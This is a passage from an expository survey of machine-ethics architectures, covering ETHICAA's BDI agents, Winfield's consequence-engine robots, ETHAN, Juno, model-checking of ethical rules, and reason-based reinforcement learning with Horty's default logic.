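The upper one is a value support, meaning that giving to x supports generosity if x is poor. The lower one is a moral rule that killing x is immoral if x is human. A moral rule can also apply to a value instead of an action, as in "being honest with a liar is quite good".

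The values and moral rules make up the agent's theory of the good, and the ordered principles make up its theory of the right. Berreby and colleagues divide their programs in the same way, but in ETHICAA the theory of the right also takes account of what the agent wants. Cointe and colleagues' example is a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is immoral under most theories of the good, but many people would accept it as right in this case. In *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (2017), Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier add that whether an act is right depends on the alternatives. If the orphan could get the apple honestly, stealing it would no longer be right, although it would be no more immoral than before.

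A variant of the murderer at the door shows how the ordering works. A is hiding in B's house, and C, who wants to kill A, threatens to kill B too unless B cooperates. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B desires to avoid trouble with C. B has three principles, with the most preferred at the top:

| Principle | Tell the truth | Lie | Refuse to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy double effect | yes | no | yes |
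| Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids | no | no | yes |
| Do what is possible and supported by a rule or desire | yes | yes | yes |

Telling the truth and refusing are tied under double effect. The next principle breaks the tie, so B should refuse. Korsgaard also recommends refusing when a murderer has announced his plan. Without a tie-breaking rule, B would face what Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma, a choice that the preferred principle cannot settle.

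### Robin Hood

ETHICAA's *Software* page offers a small answer set program from 2015 about an agent named Robin Hood. Agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person, and he wants to court Marian and steal from anyone rich. The program classifies giving as generous and stealing and taxing as the opposite. Robin's moral rule is that generosity towards the poor is moral, so the program infers that giving to Paul is moral and taxing him is immoral.

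Robin has six principles, which Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Ethics and autonomous agents*, explain in words. The program applies them to eleven possible actions. In order of preference, they are:

| Principle | The action must be possible and | Actions that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| perfAct | moral and desired, and neither immoral nor undesired | none |
| dutNR | moral, and neither immoral nor undesired | give to Paul |
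| desNR | desired, and neither immoral nor undesired | steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |
| dutFst | moral and not immoral | give to Paul |
| nR | neither immoral nor undesired | all eleven |
| desFst | desired | steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |

"Undesired" means that Robin has a desire against the action, which is stronger than having no desire for it. (The 2017 report describes desFst as covering everything not undesirable, but its published results fit "desired".) No action is perfect, because Robin doesn't particularly want to give his money away. Only giving to Paul satisfies the next principle, so it is the right action.

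If Robin ranked desNR above dutNR, giving to Paul would no longer be right. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian would all be right instead, and the program could not choose among them. His theory of the good would not change. An observer who saw only that Robin had stopped giving to the poor could not tell whether he had changed his values or put his desires first.

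In the program's encoding, a gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. This causes no trouble while the program judges one immediate action at a time, but if it updated its beliefs after a gift to Paul and ran again, Paul would be among the rich people Robin desires to steal from. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), a later report with the same title, describes a similar problem. If Little John robs a rich man and becomes rich, Robin should not immediately treat him as rich, because Little John is going to give the money away.

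### Judging with more or less knowledge

An agent judges another by running the same four steps and checking whether the other's action is among the results. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment according to whose knowledge the procedure uses.

In a blind judgment, the judge knows only what the other agent did, and uses its own beliefs, values and principles. Suppose Little John gives money to Peter. Robin believes that Peter is rich and that the right action is to give to Paul, so he judges Little John unethical.

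In a partly informed judgment, the judge replaces one part of its own knowledge with the other agent's, either its beliefs and desires, its theory of the good, or its theory of the right. For example, Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin combines these beliefs with his own values and principles, giving to Peter becomes the right action, so Robin judges Little John ethical. Knowing the other agent's theory of the good is useful when agents have different duties. A person can judge whether a doctor has followed the medical code, for instance, without being bound by it.

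In a fully informed judgment, the judge replaces its own beliefs and values with the other agent's and reproduces that agent's whole procedure. This shows whether the other agent follows its own ethics, which is useful for checking whether an organisation follows its published code. But an agent with terrible values would pass if it acted on them consistently, and the judge would need its own theory of the good to object to those values.

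"Unethical" is a harsh word for an action that fails the blind test. Giving to Peter breaks none of Robin's moral rules and even satisfies one of his principles, nR. It fails only because Robin's procedure selects a better action. By the same test, Little John would be unethical if he courted Marian or simply waited. This would be true even if he were too poor to give anything, because a blind judgment is based on what is possible for Robin. Checking only for immoral actions would be fairer to strangers, and the model can do this by testing an action against the moral rules alone.

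The model does not include a method for finding out what other agents believe and value. Those agents may tell the judge, but they may also lie. Little John, for example, could excuse almost any gift by saying he thought the recipient was poor. The judge could instead infer another agent's rules from its behaviour. In an example from the 2018 report, Little John thinks it is immoral to steal from the poor, while Friar Tuck thinks it is immoral to steal from anyone. As Boissier and colleagues point out, Little John cannot learn that Friar Tuck's rule is more general just by checking how well Friar Tuck's behaviour complies with each rule.

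### Traders with environmental values

The project's larger example is a stock market simulated in JaCaMo, a platform for programming many agents in a shared environment. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier ran a first version with two ethical agents in 2016 (*Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*). The 2017 version has ten ethical agents, ten agents without ethics, and fifty that place random orders to keep the market active. The agents trade shares in four companies, AB Science, Accor, EDF and Legrand, and each starts with a random portfolio worth about €500.

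The agents with and without ethics use the same rule to decide which trades are desirable. They buy when the average price over the last twenty minutes is above the average over the last forty, and otherwise they sell. If the price moves more than two standard deviations from its average, they do the reverse.

The ethical agents also have environmental values. They believe that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has a label from the FSC, a forestry certification body. Trading Legrand shares therefore supports the value of environmental reporting and counts as moral. EDF produces nuclear energy, which in this encoding supports the fight against climate change but conflicts with promoting renewable energy. Trading EDF shares therefore counts as both moral and immoral.

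In the 2016 version, the ethical agents have three ranked principles. They prefer a trade that is desirable, moral and not immoral, then one that is desirable and not immoral, and then one that is moral and neither immoral nor undesirable. Unlike Robin, they rank desire above duty, so they prefer a profitable trade in a company without a label to a Legrand trade they have no financial reason to make.

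Cointe and colleagues give the ethical agents' total trades over ten runs of thirty minutes in the 2017 version:

| Company | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 |
| EDF | 0 | 0 |
| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 |

The zeros for EDF follow from the principles, which exclude any immoral action, even one that is also moral. An agent that starts with EDF shares can therefore never sell them. An environmentalist investor would probably want to get rid of such shares, but the encoding treats buying and selling as the same kind of involvement. For the same reason, selling Legrand shares is as moral as buying them, so an agent could keep acting morally by repeatedly buying and selling the same shares.

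Legrand accounts for about 48% of the trades. Cointe and colleagues give 49% and attribute the high share to Legrand's label. This is plausible, since an even split between the three companies the agents were willing to trade would be 33%. But Cointe and colleagues do not give the same figures for the ten agents without ethics, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from price movements.

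The judgment rule printed in 2017 raises another doubt. A trade that satisfies one principle is ruled out only if another trade satisfies a preferred principle *and fails the first*. A Legrand trade that is desirable and moral is also desirable and not immoral, so it satisfies both principles and cannot rule out an Accor trade that satisfies only the less preferred one. Unless the program that ran differed from the printed rule, or another principle made the difference, the agents had no ethical reason to prefer Legrand. The version printed for Robin Hood avoids this problem because it lacks the extra condition.

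Cointe and colleagues say they cannot yet tell how much ethical trading would cost an investor, or how a given number of ethical agents would affect a market. Answering either question would take a more realistic trading strategy than the one they used.

### From judgments to trust

In these early simulations, the agents judge only their own trades. The 2018 version adds judgments of others. Whenever a trade goes through, an ethical agent checks whether it conforms to the agent's own ethics, and updates its image of the traders involved:

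image = total weight of conforming actions / total weight of all judged actions

In the market, every trade has the same weight. An image is "improper" below 0.4, "neutral" from 0.4 to 0.6, and "congruent" above 0.6. When an image reaches a set threshold, the agent adds a belief that it trusts the other trader. An agent can also form separate moral images of the same trader for different sets of rules, so it could, for example, trust that trader only on environmental matters.

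The weights and thresholds can express moral attitudes towards judging. Boissier and colleagues suggest representing forgiveness by giving recent actions more weight. Suppose a trader's first four trades break the judge's rules and its next four conform. With equal weights, its image is 0.5, which is neutral. If each recent trade counts three times as much as an old one, the image is 12/16 = 0.75, and the trader becomes congruent. Tolerance could mean using a low moral threshold until the judge has seen enough behaviour. Since judging is an action, an agent could also have a rule that it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness.

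Boissier and colleagues ran the market with three groups of ethical agents, each with a different theory of the good, and plotted one agent's images of the others. As expected, its images of agents that shared its ethics stayed at similar values. Most of its other images moved slowly towards a value that depended on the judged agent's behaviour. Its images of some random traders, however, stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because those traders had to trade particular shares and so could never act morally, or could never act immorally, by the judging agent's standards.

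A random trader with the right shares can therefore get a perfect image without having any ethics. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not try to work out other agents' intentions. A low image is just as hard to interpret, because it could result from different values, principles or views of the situation. The published results show that an agent can recognise others who trade as it would, but not whether trusting them leads to better cooperation.

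### Where "moral" and "right" come from

In 2016, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier objected in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* that the model does not explain in detail how an action comes to be right, fair or moral. They added that it ignores an action's effect on the world and the causal links between events. Catherine Tessier was also a main author of the project's 2017 report.

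The objection is a little too strong. The program uses a general rule and the belief that Paul is poor to infer that giving to him is moral, so the verdict changes if the belief does. The model also includes the consequences of actions, although the program uses them mainly to decide what is desirable. But the programmer does stipulate that giving is generous and that trading nuclear shares conflicts with renewable energy, and the program cannot check either claim against the action's effects.

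The objection is strongest for principles that depend on causes. In the example of the murderer at the door, the table marks telling the truth as satisfying double effect, although it leads the murderer to his victim. To derive that entry, a program would have to determine whether A's death is a means to B's safety and whether B's safety is a proportionate reason for it. The model represents neither, so the entry can only reflect its authors' judgment. The 2017 version of the example uses two simpler principles that do not mention double effect.

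Cointe and colleagues largely concede the point. In 2016 they wrote that the principles needed a more precise definition, and in 2017 they proposed adding causal reasoning, citing Berreby and colleagues' work on it. The 2018 report still describes the principles as abstract functions that somebody has to fill in. In their defence, they designed a general architecture in which moral rules, values and principles are parameters. This is reasonable for agents that judge one another, because a judge can replace its own values with another agent's only if the procedure does not depend on particular values. Bonnemains and colleagues also admit that they have not described how to determine the orderings their own formal model relies on.

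## Robots that check actions before acting: the consequence engine, ETHAN and Juno

A robot has to get its facts from sensors, whereas the traders in ETHICAA's simulated market get all of theirs from their programmers. It also has to decide within a second or so and carry on with its ordinary job. Several groups have therefore put the ethical reasoner in a separate layer that checks the ordinary controller's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. Early designs, such as Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for military robots, mainly vetoed actions. Later ones also rank the options, and some make the robot interrupt its job to help somebody.

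### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The engine simulates each action open to the robot, predicts what will happen to the robot and anybody nearby, and scores the danger to each. A safe outcome scores 0, a slow collision 4 and a fall into a hole 10. Consequentialist ethics suits this kind of robot because a simulation can estimate consequences. According to Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, it is much harder to think how to build a robot with deontological or virtue ethics.

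In Winfield and colleagues' example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide before the human reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the human falls in |

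If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses an action that leaves the human least unsafe. In this case, it turns right and bumps into the human. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Asimov's first law, but they don't claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

As written, the rule ignores the robot's own safety whenever the human's safety depends on what the robot does. Suppose the human is walking past the hole, and the only danger to her is that the robot might turn right and hit her. The danger to her is then 0 for three of the actions and 4 for the other. Since she isn't equally safe under all four, the robot may take any of the three that score 0, including driving straight into the hole.

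For the physical trials, Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, and a tracking system gave A the position of everything. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could rescue H by getting in its way.

The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. In half a second it could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. Each action was a move to a point on a grid. The program scored the points by adding up several factors instead of applying the two-part rule literally. One factor drew A towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger.

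### Two robots in danger

On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When H was heading for the hole, A rescued it every time and then went on to its goal. Winfield and colleagues then added a second stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title, gives the counts:

| Robots rescued | Runs |
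|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

A rescued at least one robot in 19 runs, or about 58%. In the other 14 it had time to rescue one, but the videos showed that it sometimes "dithered", as Winfield puts it, setting off towards one robot, then turning towards the other and reaching neither in time.

This happens because the engine starts afresh every half-second and keeps no record of a rescue already under way. When H and H2 are in equal danger, a slight change in their positions can switch A's target from one to the other. A did better when chance broke the tie, for instance because one robot started a moment earlier and the engine detected its danger first. In the three runs where A rescued both, it dealt with the first robot quickly enough to reach the second. Starting afresh also helps, because the engine assumes that H will travel in a straight line, which isn't quite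 true, and each new simulation corrects the error.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should decide on one. This is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose life matters more, but A could have stopped dithering without preferring either robot, by picking one at random and sticking with it. That would have been fair to both and would probably have saved one in most of the 14 runs.

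### Checking every case

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of a system, including situations that trials can miss, and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine for AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents.

The checker needs a finite number of states, so a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre replaces the arena. The robot can move to any square in one step, and each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The new engine closes the gap in the original rule by first selecting the actions that are best for the humans, then choosing from these the ones that are best for the robot.

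Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human. They did prove that a human never falls in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human.

A second model checker, which calculates probabilities, found that human 1 never falls in and human 2 falls in about 72% of the time. The engine doesn't rank one human above the other, so a designer who read only the ethical rules would not have expected this difference. It arises because the robot always moves to the far corner first, and from there the hole blocks its way to human 2.

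These probabilities differ greatly from the results of the physical trials. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole arena in one step. They also checked the engine without a specific environment, using four abstract actions that could each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if all the other actions do too. This result doesn't depend on the grid, but it concerns only predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop in time, the engine will let her fall in.

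### ETHAN: choosing the least bad plan

ETHAN is a language for programming BDI agents that control uncrewed aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical and that its designers have checked them against the Rules of the Air that pilots must follow. The agent uses its ethical reasoner only when it has no ordinary plan for a situation or has tried one without success. It then gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. A policy ranks these concerns by seriousness for each phase of flight.

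In one example, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The concerns, with 4 as the most serious, are damage to the aircraft itself (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). The planner offers three plans:

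| Plan | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, airport hardware | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, people | 1, 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious violation in each plan and turns left, because that plan's most serious violation ranks 2, while those of the other plans rank 3 or 4. Going straight on would violate only one concern, but it is the worst one. The agent breaks ties by counting the violations at each rank from the top down, as Drechsler and Plump's small engine in C does.

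Tie-breaking also matters when the aircraft is low on fuel in another example. Landing in a field with power lines violates concerns of ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1. Landing in a field with people violates ranks 5 and 2, and landing on an empty road violates ranks 4 and 2. The agent rules out the field with people, then chooses the road because it does not violate rank 3.

Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how severe or likely the violation would be. In the brake example, a remote chance of hitting the staff member counts as much as a near certainty. The aircraft would therefore wreck itself and the runway lights to avoid even a tiny risk to one person.

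They used a third example for the model checking. Another aircraft approaches head-on, and the Rules of the Air require a turn to the right. If the turn fails, the planner offers a left turn, a return to base or an emergency landing. The checker let the other aircraft appear and disappear at any time and let each plan succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the agent chooses a plan that violates a concern, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each property took under half a minute to check.

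Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe another check, from a 2016 version of this work. The aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and the checker varies which landing sites are available. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. This tests the policy as well as the program, because people decided beforehand which choice was right.

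A mistake in the published code shows why both types of check are useful. The listing for the brake example has the ranks upside down, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft, so the agent would go straight on and risk hitting the manned aircraft. This is probably only a slip in the listing, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But the reversed ranks would have passed a check that the agent always chooses the least unethical plan, because the agent would still be following its policy. Checking that it turns left would have revealed the mistake.

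### Juno: an encoding that changes with the context

ETHAN's rankings depend on the phase of flight, but Dennis and her co-authors had no general account of how an encoding should change with circumstances. Juno, a BDI agent, supplies one. It contains a HERA reasoner, so it can apply several principles to the same causal model.

Dennis and colleagues define a context specification as a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The condition φ says when the context applies, for example "it is night". The update function f takes the current encoding and returns the version to use while φ is true. In their example of a smart home, the default encoding gives people's safety a utility of 50, being able to see 10 and using electricity −1. The contexts change it as follows:

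| Context | Change to the default |
|---|---|
| Day | people can see without the lights |
| Night | being able to see is worth 0, and being awake has a utility of −1 and harms the residents |

In the evening, when neither the day nor the night context applies, turning on the lights scores 10 − 1 = 9, so a utilitarian agent turns them on. The lights would only waste electricity during the day, when people can see anyway, and at night, when seeing is worth nothing.

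Juno repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs:

1. It turns information from sensors into beliefs and draws further conclusions from them.
2. It goes back to the default encoding and applies the update function of every context that holds.
3. HERA judges which actions are permissible under the new encoding.
4. Juno carries out one of the permissible actions, or does nothing if there are none.

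Going back to the default prevents old updates from piling up. Dennis and colleagues require that contexts which can hold at the same time never assign different values to the same thing, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. This makes exceptions awkward to write. A designer couldn't have a night context that penalises waking people and a fire context that removes the penalty, because a fire can break out at night. The designer would have to restrict the night context to nights without a fire. Dennis and colleagues leave real conflicts between contexts to later work.

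In the case study, Juno can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The utilitarian agent turns on the lights in the evening and evacuates the house if there is a fire. If the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents, it turns on the console, because the games keep the children quiet.

The Kantian agent turns on the console so that presents can be wrapped, but not so that a parent can watch television. HERA's Kantian principle allows an action to use people as a means only if one of the action's goals also benefits them, and the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's programme. Their enjoyment of the games doesn't count because it isn't one of the system's goals. If a designer made it a goal, the agent would turn on the console in both cases.

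The Kantian principle can only rule out actions. On a quiet evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, so Dennis and colleagues let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions.

They then used AJPF to check one safety property for both agents, under every combination and sequence of contexts:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

□ means "always", B "the agent believes", ◇ "eventually" and D "the agent attempts". The property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will eventually try to evacuate the house. Both agents satisfy it. If a householder later changed the settings so that the property no longer held, the checker could give an example where the agent fails to evacuate.

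The guarantee concerns the agent's beliefs, so it would still hold if the smoke detector failed and the house burned down with everyone inside. It requires only an attempt, which may fail, and sets no deadline. It also allows false alarms, so a system that evacuated the house every ten minutes would satisfy it. A designer can add properties to exclude some of these cases, but no property of the agent's reasoning can guarantee that the smoke detector works.

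### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher hold that a system needs further checking even when its users have inspected and approved its encoding, because of a problem they met when they ran Juno with the principle of double effect.

There is a fire in the house at night. Leaving the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety has a utility of 10. The system can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. It should do both, for a total of 9. But people need the lights on to see their way out. Turning on the lights would therefore use something bad as a means to something good, which the principle of double effect forbids. Evacuating without the lights achieves nothing, so that isn't permissible either. No option passes, and the system leaves everybody in the burning house.

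None of the statements in the encoding looks wrong, and most people would probably have approved them. Dennis and Fisher admit that they hadn't fully grasped the conditions of double effect. The people who built Juno couldn't agree on a solution at first, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. If the program then sets the use of electricity to false, people can still see and leave, so using electricity no longer counts as a means to their leaving. Splitting the event gives the right answer here only because people already know what the answer should be. The same method also lets an encoder permit the push in the footbridge case.

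Dennis and Fisher's published simplified model needs another correction. Double effect also requires the agent to intend something good. In the model, the intended consequence of an evacuation is that people leave the house, which has no stated utility. The 10 points are for people being safe, which isn't listed as an intended consequence. If unlisted utilities count as zero, double effect forbids the evacuation even in daylight. The encoder would also have to list safety as an intended consequence. This is easy to miss, which supports Dennis and Fisher's argument against relying on approval alone.

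Dennis and Fisher compare the two types of check to engineering's usual distinction between verification, which means checking that a program correctly implements its specification, and validation, which means checking that the specification is the right one. Verification could show, for example, that the program always chooses the least bad option according to its theory. Running the system on scenarios with an agreed answer, such as a fire at night, helps with validation, but only for the scenarios somebody thinks of. They suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat such checks as it learns and report any preference that conflicts with standard ethics.

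### Practical challenges and a proposed architecture

Even if philosophers settled every moral question, ethical reasoners would still be hard to build, according to Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They identify six difficulties from the systems that existed at the time:

- Several concerns, such as safety, privacy and autonomy, can be at stake together, and it's hard to reduce them to one number.
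- Different concerns need different evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but not a threat to somebody's free will.
- The robot often has to decide in a fraction of a second.
- It sometimes has to propose an action of its own or find something out, as well as veto bad proposals. A home robot might make sure that its owner knows the risks of smoking, and then let the owner smoke.
- People need to be able to follow its reasons.
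- Its designers need to be able to verify it.

Dennis and Fisher consider the second difficulty particularly neglected. Arkin's team assumed that a weapon system could identify its targets accurately. The systems in the other case studies either used very simple evidence or received the relevant facts ready-made.

They propose dividing the work between a set of "evidential reasoners" and an "ethical arbiter". Each reasoner assesses the robot's options for one concern and expresses the results as logical statements. In Dennis's slides, the concerns are safety, privacy, dignity and politeness. The arbiter then applies ethical rules to these statements and determines which of the robot's options are acceptable. It is a declarative program, such as a BDI agent or a logic program, so people can read its rules and verify it separately from the rest of the system.

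Dennis and Fisher say that this architecture doesn't solve any of the six problems. It lets different people work on them separately, but the arbiter depends entirely on the statements it receives. If the privacy reasoner fails to account for a camera in the bedroom, the arbiter can apply its rules correctly and still approve the wrong action.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built something similar for Nao robots, but its only source of evidence was a simulator. If the simulator predicts that every task the robot is considering would leave a human in danger, a planner adds three places where the robot could intercept the human. A BDI agent then compares all the options by Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. A recorder logs the agent's beliefs and comparisons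 so people can examine them later. Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, but don't recommend them for real robots.

A second Nao stood in for the human. Without orders, the ethical robot kept away from a dangerous object, but it walked up to the object when ordered to. When the second Nao walked towards the danger, the ethical robot disregarded the order it had been given, blocked the other robot's way, and then went back to following its order. Bremner and colleagues describe one run of each experiment, which they call representative, so they give no success rate to compare with the 2014 trials.

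They also verified the agent's code, but the time this took rose steeply with the number of options. With two options, each law took less than a minute to check, and the model had 1,192 states. With three, the checker still hadn't finished after a week, so they stopped it. They then added assumptions, for example that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. With these, each check finished in 64 to 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states. However, when the robot goes to the rescue, it compares five options: the two objects it could walk to and the three places to intercept. The result probably extends to five, since the program compares options in pairs, but they didn't verify this with the model checker.

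The properties can contain mistakes too. Bremner and colleagues' printed formula for the first law swaps two tasks, so it requires that the chosen task is never the safer one for the human. This is presumably another slip, because their explanation in words is correct and the checker would have rejected the printed formula. A mistaken formula that happened to be true of the system would be more dangerous, because the checker would confirm it and the designers might never notice.

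The added assumptions might also be false in the real world. Bremner and colleagues suggest running a monitor alongside the robot to compare events with the assumptions behind the proof. If an assumption fails, the monitor can report that the robot is in a situation the proof doesn't cover.

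## Reasons as rules inside reinforcement learning

Programmers wrote the ordinary behaviour of most robots and agents described so far. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns its behaviour by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training produces a policy, which maps each state to an action. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, and the policy selects the action with the highest estimate. If a neural network makes the estimates, it is hard to tell why the policy selects one action over another.

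### Morality in the reward

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) argues that rewarding an agent for good behaviour, the obvious way to make it act ethically, builds in a consequentialist view of ethics. Its running example is a robot that carries packages over a narrow bridge that people also use. The robot can knock people into the river, where they drown unless it pulls them out. A designer could set a reward of +1 for a delivery, +1 for a rescue and −1 for pushing somebody in. If one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, the robot does whatever has the higher expected total reward. Nobody has decided that a rescue justifies a push, and the robot's choice depends on the rewards, the odds and how long a person can stay afloat.

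Dargasz thinks that rewards exclude some moral theories from the start, because philosophers disagree about whether every theory can be restated in terms of the value of outcomes. This is only partly right, because a reward can also depend on the action itself. A designer could penalise every lie, whatever its results. But maximising total reward would still make the agent consequentialist, whatever the designer rewards. For example, the agent would tell one lie now to avoid telling two later, which a strict rule against lying forbids.

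Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues argue in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) that learned policies don't easily capture exceptions to norms, or duties that arise only after a violation. They add that a designer who trains the norms into an agent has to retrain it from scratch whenever the norms change.

### Reasons as default rules

Dargasz's alternative builds on a proposal by Kevin Baum and colleagues and uses the philosopher John Horty's theory of reasons. For Horty, a reason is a fact that supports doing something, and a default rule links the fact to the conclusion it supports. The bridge robot needs two such rules:

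δ₁: B → C (somebody is on the bridge, so do not push anyone off)
δ₂: D → R (somebody is drowning, so rescue them)

The rules also have a priority order, which may be incomplete. To find out which rules an agent should act on, Horty considers each set S of rules that it might accept. A rule is binding relative to S if it is:

- **triggered:** the facts and the conclusions of S together imply the rule's premise;
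- **not conflicted:** the facts and the conclusions of S do not imply that the rule's conclusion is false;
- **not defeated:** no triggered rule with a higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, excludes this rule's conclusion.

A set of rules is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Horty calls such a set a "proper scenario". An ideal reasoner acts on a stable set.

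The robot's reasoning unit applies this test and then has to turn the resulting obligations into movements. Dargasz distinguishes moral goals, such as R, from moral constraints, such as C. For each goal, a neural network learns to achieve it as fast as possible, and only the action this network selects conforms to the goal. For a constraint, another network estimates which actions risk violating it, and all other actions conform. Two obligations conflict if no action conforms to both.

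If the accepted rules include a goal, the network for that goal takes control of the robot. If they include only constraints, the robot continues its delivery, but a filter blocks unsafe actions. The robot then takes whichever remaining action the delivery policy ranks highest.

### One conflict, from facts to obligation

Suppose the robot is next to a person on the bridge, who is one square further down the map, and somebody else is drowning. The simulator reports B and D, which trigger both rules. The rescue network selects "down". The constraint permits left, right, up, pulling someone out and standing still, but not "down". The two obligations have no action in common, so the reasoning unit adds ¬(C ∧ R) to its facts and tests each set of rules:

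| Set S | Binding rules if neither has priority | Binding rules if δ₂ has priority |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | none |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁, δ₂ | none | none |

If neither rule has priority, the set containing only δ₁ and the set containing only δ₂ are both stable, and the robot picks one at random so that it doesn't get stuck. If δ₂ has priority, it defeats δ₁, and only the set containing δ₂ is stable. The robot is then obligated to rescue, so the rescue network takes over and the robot moves down, even though this may push the person into the river.

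The conflict arises only because the robot treats rescuing someone as taking the fastest route to them. If waiting for the bridge to clear counted as part of a rescue, both obligations would permit standing still. The same definition makes two moral goals conflict whenever their networks select different next moves, even if the robot has time to achieve both.

### Feedback that cites a reason

The robot starts without any rules. A "moral judge", which could be a person, a group or a program, watches it. When the robot acts wrongly, the judge names the obligation it should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it. For example, if the robot delivers its package while somebody drowns, the judge returns the pair (R, D). The robot adds the rule D → R and ranks it above every rule it was acting on at the time. If the robot already has both rules and chooses δ₁ in the conflict on the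 bridge, it uses the same feedback to rank δ₂ above δ₁, which settles all later conflicts between them.

A rule from the judge is more informative than a penalty, which doesn't identify the fact that mattered. Because the judge supplies the rule directly, there is also no need to search for a principle that fits a set of verdicts, as GenEth does. But the new rule gets priority over all the rules the robot was acting on, including any that had nothing to do with the mistake.

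The published procedure also adds priorities but never removes them. Suppose the robot has learned to put rescues first, and a judge with a different view then says it should have avoided the push. Each rule now has priority over the other, so each defeats the other when they conflict. The only stable set is the empty one, which leaves the robot with no obligations. It could then push one person off the bridge and ignore the other if that was the best way to deliver the package. More feedback about the conflict wouldn't help, because the robot is no longer acting on any rule that the new one could outrank. This problem didn't arise in Dargasz's tests because they used a single judge, a program with fixed priorities.

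### The bridge experiments

Dargasz tested the robot in a simulated 7-by-7 grid. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the lower shore and falls in at a dangerous spot. After training the networks, she let the judge spend 100 episodes teaching the robot to put rescues first. In 1,000 test episodes, the robot always delivered its package. Somebody fell into the water in 631 of them, and the robot always carried out the rescue. It pushed somebody off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same number in which it detected a conflict. The robot had therefore learned both rules and their order, and it acted on them.

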